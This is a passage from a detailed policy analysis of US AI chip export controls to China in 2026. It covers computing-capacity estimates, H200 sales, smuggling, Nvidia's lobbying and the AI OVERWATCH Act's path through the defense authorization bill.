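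The third figure, that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. The American total counts chips designed by American companies, wherever they are made.

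The CNAS and IFP estimates both rely on SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg for Huawei's output, so an error in those forecasts would skew both estimates in the same direction. The broad conclusion would hold even if the error were large. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, far more than most analysts expected, and still put its output at only 4 percent of Nvidia's. A later paper, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, puts Huawei's output at under 1 percent of the capacity produced by its American competitors.

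### How much each kind of sale would narrow the gap

IFP also modeled how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026. It assumed that American buyers get three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China, and that Chinese companies together make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. The same calculation applies to the H200, which has about 26 percent of a B300's processing performance.

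| What China acquires in 2026 | American advantage in new computing power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips only | 31 to 1 | IFP |
| Chinese-made chips and about 80,000 H200s | About 27 to 1 | IFP's method applied to Nvidia's third-quarter sales |
| Chinese-made chips and H200s up to the January cap | About 13 to 1 | IFP's method applied to the CNAS estimate |
| Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips equal to 4 percent of American output | 11.7 to 1 | IFP |
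| Chinese-made chips and large purchases of a cut-down Blackwell chip | 4 to 1 | IFP |

All these figures assume that chipmakers can fill Chinese orders without making fewer chips for anyone else. The figure of 80,000 H200s comes from dividing the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter by an assumed price of $30,000 each.

By this measure, the ban on restricted chips matters more than the review of covered ones. The cut-down Blackwell chip in the table is the B30A, which Nvidia had planned for China with half the B300's performance. It would score about 30,000, so S. 4456 would ban it. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip cut down by 30 to 50 percent, but later that year he declined to approve the B30A. BIS is not licensing such chips today, so the ban would mostly protect against a future decision to allow them.

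The ratios can also make licensed H200 sales look less important than they are. A country far behind in total computing power can still match one leading company if it concentrates enough chips in a few places. CNAS compares 900,000 H200s to nearly all the computing power that OpenAI had in use in late 2025. A later IFP analysis equates one OpenAI-sized laboratory with about two million H200s, more than twice as many, so the comparison is rough. Either way, sales on that scale could support a very large developer. But they would matter less each year if American computing power kept tripling annually while exports to China stayed fixed.

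### What BIS approved, and what reached China

The published figures on H200 sales seem to conflict because some are for orders, some for approvals and some for shipments. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. BIS had approved about 879,000 chips by May, close to the estimated cap. But Feith told senators in June that China had received no H200s as of April. Exports were still minimal in July and picked up only in August.

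Nvidia then took in $2.4 billion, which is the best public measure of actual sales. That amounts to roughly 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

Those sales have stopped. Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's acting chief executive, announced the halt on November 17. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

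Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to Huang's resignation and to export rules issued the day before. The timing fits, but those rules cover data centers outside China and would not have prevented Nvidia from using its H200 licenses. Political caution or weak Chinese orders could also explain the decision.

### Why Beijing turned chips away

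In January 2026, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". The government also discussed exceptions for universities and research. It published no formal ban, so it could loosen or tighten the restrictions without announcing a policy change.

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because China was too short of computing power to turn them down for long. Some evidence supports that view. After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Washington offered the H200, and Beijing began admitting H200s in August. But Beijing resisted for longer than a short-term bargaining tactic would require, and it approved imports case by case.

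Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been waiting for Blackwell or already getting better chips through smuggling and remote access. Beijing might also want a limited supply of H200s. FDD (2026), the policy institute linked to FDD Action, argued in July that easing the shortage would give China time to move more fully to its own chips. Letting in small batches of H200s would help with that while leaving most of the market to domestic companies.

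Beijing has also condemned the American export bills, even though it was discouraging purchases of some of the chips they would restrict. A government can prefer domestic chips and still want the option of buying foreign ones, particularly the Blackwell chips that the bill would block.

Beijing's policy makes the bill's near-term effect hard to measure. With Nvidia no longer shipping, there would be few sales to review, and canceling existing licenses would mainly stop sales that might otherwise resume. The bill would matter more if Beijing decided to accept H200s, because Nvidia could then ship hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS has already approved.

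### Nvidia's lost revenue

A former congressional staff member called Nvidia the bill's biggest opponent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council also opposed the bill, arguing that the chip bills could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export control policy.

China once provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so closing that market permanently could be expensive. Companies use some of that revenue to develop new chips. But Nvidia has grown very quickly without it. *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實* (黃, 2026) reported that the $2.4 billion from licensed sales was about 2.1 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue. Total revenue had doubled in a year, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without counting any Chinese data center sales.

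Shortages further reduce the cost to Nvidia. TSMC makes the H200 with the same four-nanometer process and advanced packaging that Blackwell needs, and it said its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. Memory is also scarce. The later IFP analysis estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory makers could not increase production at all. Together, those B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the 100,000 H200s. In that situation, Nvidia could replace most of the lost Chinese revenue by selling better chips elsewhere, but it would lose more once supply caught up with demand.

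Some of the think tank criticism concerned another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which Banks also led. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would hurt American chipmakers without helping national security. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that chipmakers would find it harder to get a fair market price. The AI OVERWATCH Act doesn't give American buyers first claim on chips, so the pricing objection applies to it much less. The broader concern about losing customers still applies, but only in countries of concern. The exemption for trusted companies, if it survives, would make some sales elsewhere easier.

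### Whether American sales would hold Huawei back

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected market at home, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

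There is evidence for Huang's concern. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, and in 2023 the company released a smartphone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Brookings' *Ball game's over* uses this example to argue that the controls backfired. Huawei also expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

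But BIS had been willing to license the H200 since January 2026. Huawei grew that year while Beijing was protecting the Chinese market from a chip that Washington had agreed to sell. BIS's conditions also slowed sales, so the test is imperfect, but it suggests that American permission does not stop Beijing from favoring Huawei. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (February 2026) reached the same conclusion. Feith adds that China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it.

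Huawei's sales are also limited more by production than by demand. Its 750,000 chips would fall short of demand, so an H200 sold to China would mostly add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it. That could change if SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, meets its goal of increasing advanced production fivefold in two years. American chips would then compete with Huawei's for the same customers, and selling them might take away money that Huawei would otherwise use to improve. Huang's argument is therefore stronger for the late 2020s than for 2026. An 18-month ban would at least give Congress a date to reconsider it.

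### Leverage over Beijing

David Sacks argued that Washington would have more leverage if Chinese AI systems ran on American chips. The White House similarly objected that the GAIN AI Act would undercut its plan to spread American technology worldwide, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

A chip keeps working after delivery, so the leverage would come mainly from threatening to withhold the next shipment or technical support. The threat works only if Chinese companies depend on American supply, and Beijing's import restrictions seem designed to prevent that dependence. Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

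However, a ban would also stop a president from offering Blackwell chips in exchange for something the United States wants, such as access to minerals. Sponsors who think a president should never trade advanced chips for concessions will see this as a benefit, but anyone who thinks such a trade could be worthwhile has a reason to prefer congressional review to a flat ban.

### Which provisions reach the Megaspeed allegations

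The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, concern smuggling and remote access, where the AI OVERWATCH Act is weakest, rather than licensed sales to China.

| How China gets the computing power | What the AI OVERWATCH Act does | What else addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale to a buyer in China | Bans restricted chips and reviews covered ones | BIS's January 2026 rule |
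| Sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Applies the same ban and review | BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 |
| Smuggling through another country | Almost nothing | The Chip Security Act and criminal prosecution |
| Remote access to chips abroad | Little in the published texts; possibly more in the December version | BIS's rule of November 16, 2026, and the Remote Access Security Act |

The bill would help most with sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. From 2022, US rules restricted advanced chip exports to Chinese companies wherever they were. Feith explains that the Biden administration moved those restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule that May without replacing it. A Chinese company still could not bring a Blackwell server to China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia apparently could buy one without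 a license. BIS clarified on May 31, 2026, that such sales need a license. The bill would put that requirement into law, so an administration could not remove it, by accident or on purpose. The requirement would apply to Megaspeed only if its ultimate parent turned out to be a company based in China.

Smuggling has probably brought China many more chips than licensed sales have. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records, but even the low end is more than three times the estimated 80,000 chips Nvidia sold under license in its third quarter of 2026.

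IFP's assumption that 4 percent of American output gets smuggled looks high. It implies the equivalent of about a million H200s in one year, more than the median estimate for all years through 2025 combined. Smuggling at half that rate would still cut the American advantage from 31 to 1 to about 17 to 1, a larger reduction than the licensed sales produced.

Unlicensed exports of Blackwell chips to China are already illegal, so a new ban would add little to prosecutors' powers. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The Chip Security Act's location tracking would help investigators find such shipments sooner. Nvidia also announced on November 30 that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software,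 which can track the chips, according to Faisal.

Jensen Huang has disputed part of the case for these measures. Just before the Senate hearing, he denied that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, apparently contradicting what he had told House investigators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026). Even if he is right about Megaspeed, the Super Micro case and the wider estimates would still be reasons to track chips.

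The AI OVERWATCH Act could make smuggling more profitable, because Chinese companies that lost access to licensed H200s would have more reason to pay for smuggled ones. The effect would be small while Beijing discourages H200 purchases, but it is a good reason to pass the Chip Security Act alongside the bill.

Neither location tracking nor a ban on exports to China would stop Chinese developers from renting machines that stay in Southeast Asia. In June, Feith told senators that another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would cover such rentals, while the AI OVERWATCH Act addressed chips going directly to China. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three bills Schumer promoted on November 10.

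Six days later, Commerce acted without Congress, issuing a rule that requires licenses for advanced chips sent to foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. It comes closer to covering the alleged conduct than anything in S. 4456. Its reach will depend on what counts as "significant" computing power and whether it covers machines already installed.

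Commerce could also withdraw the rule. In 2025 it introduced a rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of, then shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the new rule appeared as Trump prepared for another round of talks with Xi. The remote access language that negotiators reportedly added to the defense bill in December would be harder to trade away, provided it requires licenses for these rentals rather than letting Commerce decide whether to require them.

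## Getting the bill into the annual defense law: the route up to November 7, 2026

The Commerce Department can write a chip rule on its own, but the AI OVERWATCH Act has to pass both chambers of Congress and survive a possible veto. Its sponsors introduced it as a separate bill in December 2025, and by June 2026 they were trying to attach it to the NDAA, the annual defense policy law.

### Why the sponsors turned to the defense bill

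A separate bill can stall for lack of time even when few lawmakers oppose it. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and the other Republican leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but Republicans who sign one defy their own leaders. In the Senate, the AI OVERWATCH Act needed the Banking Committee's approval, floor time from Majority Leader John Thune and, in most cases, 60 votes to end debate. Trump could then veto it without putting anything else at risk. By early November 2026, neither chamber had voted on it as a separate bill.

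The NDAA avoids some of these problems. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, so leaders make time for it. To block one provision, a president has to veto the whole bill, which in 2026 included a military pay raise. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 in a dispute over social media companies and the names of military bases. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

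The drawback is that negotiators can remove a provision in private, without a recorded vote on it. A chip provision can also fail because of unrelated disputes, and the 2026 defense bill had several.

### Who can stop the bill at each step

The armed services committees write the NDAA, but other committees have jurisdiction over chip exports, so a provision like this one needs approval from more people than an ordinary defense provision does.

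| Step | Who can stop the provision | How |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the House bill | House Rules Committee | Deny the amendment a floor vote |
| Getting into the Senate bill | Chair and senior minority member of Senate Armed Services | Leave it out of the manager's package |
| Clearance by the committees that handle chip exports | Leaders of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking | Object to its inclusion |
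| House-Senate negotiation | Leaders of the armed services committees and of both parties | Leave it out of the final text |
| Final votes | A House majority, or 41 senators | Vote down the whole NDAA, or refuse to end debate on it |
| Signature | The president | Veto the whole NDAA, subject to an override |

Clearance is a custom with no legal force. The armed services leaders usually ask for consent from the chair and senior minority member of each committee responsible for the subject. For the AI OVERWATCH Act, these were Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks in the House, and Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren in the Senate. Mast, Meeks and Warren had sponsored or cosponsored the bill, so only Scott's consent was in doubt.

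This custom had worked against Scott a year earlier. He wanted the ROAD to Housing Act included in the 2025 defense law, and Democrats on both committees concerned agreed. French Hill, who chaired the House committee, did not agree, and the final text left the bill out, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*.

The negotiation gives a few people even more power. The rules of a formal conference committee generally confine negotiators to what the two chambers have passed, but recent defense bills have mostly come out of informal talks, which have no such limit. Negotiators in these talks can add a provision that neither chamber has voted on as easily as they can drop one. The ability to add one mattered a great deal for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

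### How the GAIN AI Act failed

Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. In 2025 it got further along this route than the AI OVERWATCH Act had by November 2026, but it still did not become law.

The Senate included the chip provision in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025 after a dispute over amendments had delayed the bill for more than a month (Breaking Defense, *Senate passes $914B defense policy bill after resolving gridlock on amendments*, 2025). The vote was on the whole defense bill, so it is a poor measure of how many senators wanted the provision. House and Senate negotiators left the provision out of the final text, which they released on December 7.

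Khawam writes that negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. It is hard to tell whose lobbying mattered more, because negotiators do not have to explain what they remove. They could remove the act without anyone in Congress voting against it. Senators who supported it could accept the defense bill without it or vote against the whole bill.

Trump announced the H200 sales the next day. He signed the NDAA on December 18, the same day Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act.

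Banks has since presented the episode as a partial success. In July 2026 his office said the administration had built the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act into its January rule on H200 exports. The rule does protect American orders from delay, but BIS can withdraw that condition at any time, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have put such a protection into law.

### The House committee vote and the January campaign

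The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up Mast's bill on January 21, 2026, and approved it 42 to 2. One member voted "present", which counts neither for nor against.

A few days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media within two days of each other. They included the activist Laura Loomer, Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier. According to Khawam, the posts shared phrases and arguments, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China, but the bill gives him no role, and Congress could at most block a sale that the administration wanted to approve.

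The shared error is good evidence that at least two people copied from the same text. It is much weaker evidence that anyone paid them, since activists often share talking points for free. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid political campaigns. That makes payment more likely, but Model Republic did not identify a funder.

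Mast blamed Nvidia, writing in a post addressed to Jensen Huang about "you and your paid minions". Nvidia had a motive, since Huang had publicly opposed the bill and the company stood to lose billions of dollars. But other companies that sell chips to China had a similar motive, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign. It is not known who paid for the campaign, or whether anyone did.

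The campaign had little visible effect on the committee, but it may have been aimed at a wider audience, because House Republican leaders and the White House could have ignored the bill more easily if Trump's supporters saw the bill as a Democratic project.

### The House passed a defense bill without it

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 4 in a 44 to 12 vote, according to MeriTalk. Mast's amendment, dated June 27, would have added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the bill on the floor.

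Before debating the NDAA, the House must adopt a rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. On June 30, the House rejected the rule, 198 to 224. The rule would also have attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, a voting bill, to the NDAA after the House passed the NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

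The House adopted a later rule, and on July 22 it passed its defense bill 216 to 212. MeriTalk reported that six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans voted against it. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) attributes most of the Democratic opposition to Trump's war in Iran. The bill contained no version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, so the Senate's text would have no House counterpart in the negotiations.

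The new rule also attached the voting legislation, now known as the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter ID requirements on voters. Republican leaders in the Senate had said they did not have the votes to pass it, so a final defense bill that included it would probably fail there. But Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the act, so he might refuse to sign a defense bill that left it out.

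### The Senate put it in a package and never voted

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA on June 12 by 18 to 9. Legis1, a legislative tracking service, counted 837 related amendments, too many for senators to vote on separately. The bill's managers can add many of them at once through the manager's package.

Banks and Warren had been pushing for months to get the chip bill into the NDAA. On July 14 Banks announced that he had "secured the inclusion" of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The package also included the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. According to a press report that his office reposted the next day, this was a sign of broad support among senior senators and the chamber's leaders.

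Banks's wording was premature. The managers can offer their package only after the Senate opens debate on the defense bill, and on the day of his announcement the Senate voted not to. The motion got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. The one Republican who voted against it was probably Thune, because a leader who votes with the winning side can ask for the vote again, and Thune immediately did. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists further motions to take up the bill on July 20, 23 and 27, but no debate followed.

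Democrats objected to the Iran war and the cost of the bill. "The NDAA, in my view, has become a referendum on the Iran war," said Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Forty-five of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted against opening debate. Many senators who wanted the chip limits were therefore holding up the bill that was supposed to include them.

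The package still had some value without a vote. In 2024, senators did not plan to take their defense bill to the floor and worked from their amendment package, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). Something similar was happening by October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, said the two chambers were already reconciling their versions. It also praised an anti-theft provision in the Senate manager's amendment, which it treated as still under consideration. Yet Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), which compared the two defense bills on October 15, still used the committee's version of the Senate text.

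By then the AI OVERWATCH Act was part of the Senate's bargaining position, which was better than being stuck in committee. But negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act even from a defense bill that the Senate had passed.

### Pressure on the administration to get it out

The administration had not taken a public position on the three chip bills when they entered the Senate package. In January, David Sacks had endorsed a post attacking Mast's bill, but with a one-word online comment that fell well short of a veto threat. Banks was describing his bill as support for Trump's policy, which made it more awkward for the White House to object.

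China objected within days. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, as rejecting "negative content about China" in the defense bill. Congress had no reason to defer to the embassy, but Trump might have been more willing to listen because he was preparing to host Xi Jinping in September.

Around the time of Xi's visit, Nvidia and AMD stepped up their own efforts to have White House and senior Commerce officials persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. This account comes from *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), which summarizes a Politico report of September 29. Huang was due at the White House that day to discuss AI with Trump and Speaker Johnson, both of whom could stop the bill. It is not known whether the NDAA came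 up.

Mills is a secondhand source and makes at least one mistake, stating that the Senate had already incorporated the bill into the NDAA. The central claim is still credible, because Nvidia had worked through the White House against the GAIN AI Act. It also fits a December report by CBS News, *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), whose sources said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But that lobbying was for chip sales to China in general, so it does not show how hard Nvidia worked against this bill.

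Other technology companies lobbied Congress directly. Roll Call reported that groups representing major AI companies and their suppliers opposed the chip bills, with Anthropic a notable exception. Warren tried to bring Nvidia's access to the president into the debate. On September 22 she wrote to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with Xi, and her office pointed out that Huang had refused to testify publicly under oath.

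### Where the bill stood on November 7

The Senate left Washington in early October with the defense bill unfinished, and Democrats won the November 3 election. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, reported on November 6 that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defense spending at $1 trillion, below the $1.15 trillion the House had just authorized. Republicans therefore had a strong reason to finish the NDAA before the new Congress met in January, while Democrats had some reason to wait. Any bill that had not become law by then would lapse and have to be reintroduced.

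On Saturday, November 7, the day before Nvidia announced its inquiry into Huang, the AI OVERWATCH Act still lacked these approvals:

- Scott had not publicly agreed to its inclusion in the final defense bill. He did so only in December.
- The leaders negotiating the final NDAA had not agreed to keep it. Roger Wicker, the Senate Armed Services chair, had accepted it for the Senate package, but his House counterparts had no such text in their bill.
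- The House had to pass the final NDAA. It had passed its own version by only four votes, and removing the voting bill could cost some Republican support.
- The Senate had to pass it too, and would normally need 60 votes to end debate. If all 53 Republicans voted to do so, they would still need seven Democrats or independents.
- Trump had to sign it, or at least not stop it. If he carried out his threat to sign nothing before the SAVE America Act, the NDAA would still become law without his signature after ten days, as long as Congress remained in session. If Congress had adjourned, it would die.

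The AI OVERWATCH Act's main advantage over the GAIN AI Act was that Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass the defense bill. The fiscal 2026 defense bill had passed the Senate easily, so its managers could drop a provision without much risk. In 2026 Republicans had to win over Democrats who were already blocking the defense bill, and keeping the chip limits was one of the easier concessions they could make. It also helped that Mast chaired the responsible House committee, which removed one likely source of objections.

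But the chipmakers were asking the same White House to intervene, and the decision rested with a handful of negotiators who could remove the provision without a vote. Democrats might also have used their leverage on Iran or the size of the budget, their stated reasons for blocking the defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act's chances of becoming law by January were probably somewhat below even. The 18-month ban in the Senate package had better prospects than a longer one.

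## Judging whether the scandal changed the bill's prospects

On November 7, the AI OVERWATCH Act still needed Tim Scott's consent, the agreement of the defense bill's negotiators, a final vote in each chamber, and Trump's signature or at least his willingness to let it become law. If the scandal helped the bill, at least one of these should have become easier to get after November 8, when Nvidia announced its inquiry into Huang. Angry statements about Huang are weak evidence of that unless they came from someone whose approval the bill still needed. Even if one of these steps did become easier, the cause could have been something else, especially the Democrats' election win on November 3.

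### The first reactions

Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks said in a joint statement on November 9 that Huang's relationship with a suspected spy made their concerns "even more urgent", and they asked Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act in the NDAA". They had urged the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China and had sponsored the bill since April, so their statement brought it no new votes. The statement confirmed that the bill's sponsors still wanted to pass it as part of the defense bill rather than in a separate vote.

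The same day, Reuters reported that lawmakers and advocates thought Congress was now more likely to pass limits on China's access to chips. The story, which The Straits Times carried, quotes Warren, Banks, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, and MacKenzie's group had endorsed all three chip bills. Supporters have a reason to say their bill is more likely to pass, so the same forecast from an opponent or a neutral vote counter would be much stronger evidence.

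MacKenzie's reasoning was better evidence than the forecast. He said the bills' remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard", and that siding with Nvidia in a fight over Chinese access to chips would now be "costly" for the White House. The White House had helped Nvidia get the GAIN AI Act removed a year earlier, so a scandal that made such help embarrassing could matter even if it changed no votes in Congress. The White House did not comment on the bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, which had opposed them, declined to discuss Nvidia's situation.

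Other opponents kept arguing against the chip provisions after the scandal broke. Nine days later, on November 17, the conservative site Townhall ran *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas. He urged Congress to leave the chip industry alone and pass a defense bill without such additions, and his case did not depend on defending Huang.

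At the Senate Banking Committee's November 19 meeting, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to bring in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler for questioning together. Scott said he would be happy to arrange it. Kennedy said he was less interested in speculation about personal relationships than in what had happened at Nvidia and whether it affected national security, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

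The choice of witnesses mattered because Bessent and Lutnick reportedly disagreed about chip exports. Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. A divided administration is less able to campaign against a bill. But Kennedy was asking for testimony, and neither he nor Scott used the exchange to endorse the AI OVERWATCH Act.

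### Republicans after Huang's return

Schumer wrote on November 23 that the administration's "rush to reinstate Jensen Huang underscores the need for Congress to act". Walker and Lotz reported that he also promised bipartisan work on policies to keep powerful American technology from the Chinese military. He did not name the AI OVERWATCH Act this time, and most of the statement was about investigating Trump, Huang and Nvidia's other executives.

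The more useful evidence from that week concerns Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, published on November 24, reported that many of them were signaling that a bill was coming, "possibly with a veto-proof majority". It cited Tom Cotton, who already sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act and called the Nvidia controversy "just the tip of the iceberg". It also cited Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, who told Politico that Warren and a number of the committee's Republicans were "going to put the screws to these people".

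Cramer's remark is weaker evidence of a veto-proof majority than it sounds. He was describing what would happen once Warren chaired the committee, and he allowed that Republican interest in legislation might fade if Trump pushed against it. He predicted a tough investigation even without a law.

A rough count also falls short of the votes needed to override a veto. If all 47 members of the current Democratic caucus voted to override, they would need 20 Republicans to reach 67. By December 7, nine Republican senators had sponsored or backed one of the chip measures or had publicly criticized Nvidia: Banks, Cotton, Ricketts, Risch, McCormick, Scott, Kennedy, Britt and Cramer. That makes 56 votes, 11 too few. Other Republicans may well have agreed with them without making news, but some of the nine had only criticized Nvidia, which is much easier than voting against a president of their own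 party.

Senators would be voting on a veto of the whole defense bill, so an override could attract Republicans who care more about military pay and weapons programs than about chips. The 2020 override got 81 votes in the Senate, but that figure is a poor guide because this year's defense bill is more divisive.

### Scott's endorsement

Scott's approval was the only one that clearly changed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's December 3 report that Scott had "for the first time signaled his support" for the chip bills. Faisal, retelling a Bloomberg story, says Scott signed off on attaching all three bills to the defense bill and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

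The two reports agree on the main point and seem to draw on separate reporting by Politico and Bloomberg. The claim that Scott was last appears only in the second, and it can only mean that he was the last to consent to including the bills, since both chambers still had to vote.

Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, but doesn't say when. Reuters had described the bills on November 9 as "slated for possible inclusion", so the leaders probably agreed after the scandal broke. If so, this would be a second approval that changed in the same four weeks.

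Scott took no public position while the bill sat in the Senate package from July to November, then backed it less than a month after Nvidia's announcement. His earlier silence does not prove that he had opposed the bills, because a committee chair can also withhold consent to get something in return or wait until the negotiators need an answer.

### The December 3 hearing

Scott gave his consent shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, so nothing Huang said that day can have caused it. The prospect of the hearing might have, because it would have been awkward for Scott to question Nvidia's chief executive on national television about chips reaching China while holding up three bills on the subject. The Senate Banking Committee hearing, titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, was billed as oversight of export controls, and Huang's private life was only part of it.

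Huang's main concession was to tell Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Reuters had noted in November that Huang and Nvidia denied such smuggling until the Justice Department brought indictments over it. After his testimony, the company could no longer argue in Congress that the problem did not exist. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain. *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that senators of both parties rejected that explanation.

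The admission helps the Chip Security Act more than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which does almost nothing about smuggled chips. But the three bills were now being promoted together, so an argument for one made it harder to drop the others. Warren described them at the time as a set that would bar chips and chipmaking equipment from going to China and require a tag on every chip that leaves the United States.

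Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. The question implies that Huang had voiced support for tighter controls, but it is unclear whether Huang meant the GAIN AI Act, the bills now in the defense package or export controls in general.

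A witness has little to lose by expressing support before a hostile committee. Huang's prepared testimony was also conciliatory. He admitted he had been slow to grasp how much Nvidia matters in world politics, and he put American national security first. Banks said afterward that the admission contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A letter from Nvidia withdrawing its objections to the AI OVERWATCH Act would be much better evidence that the company had changed its position.

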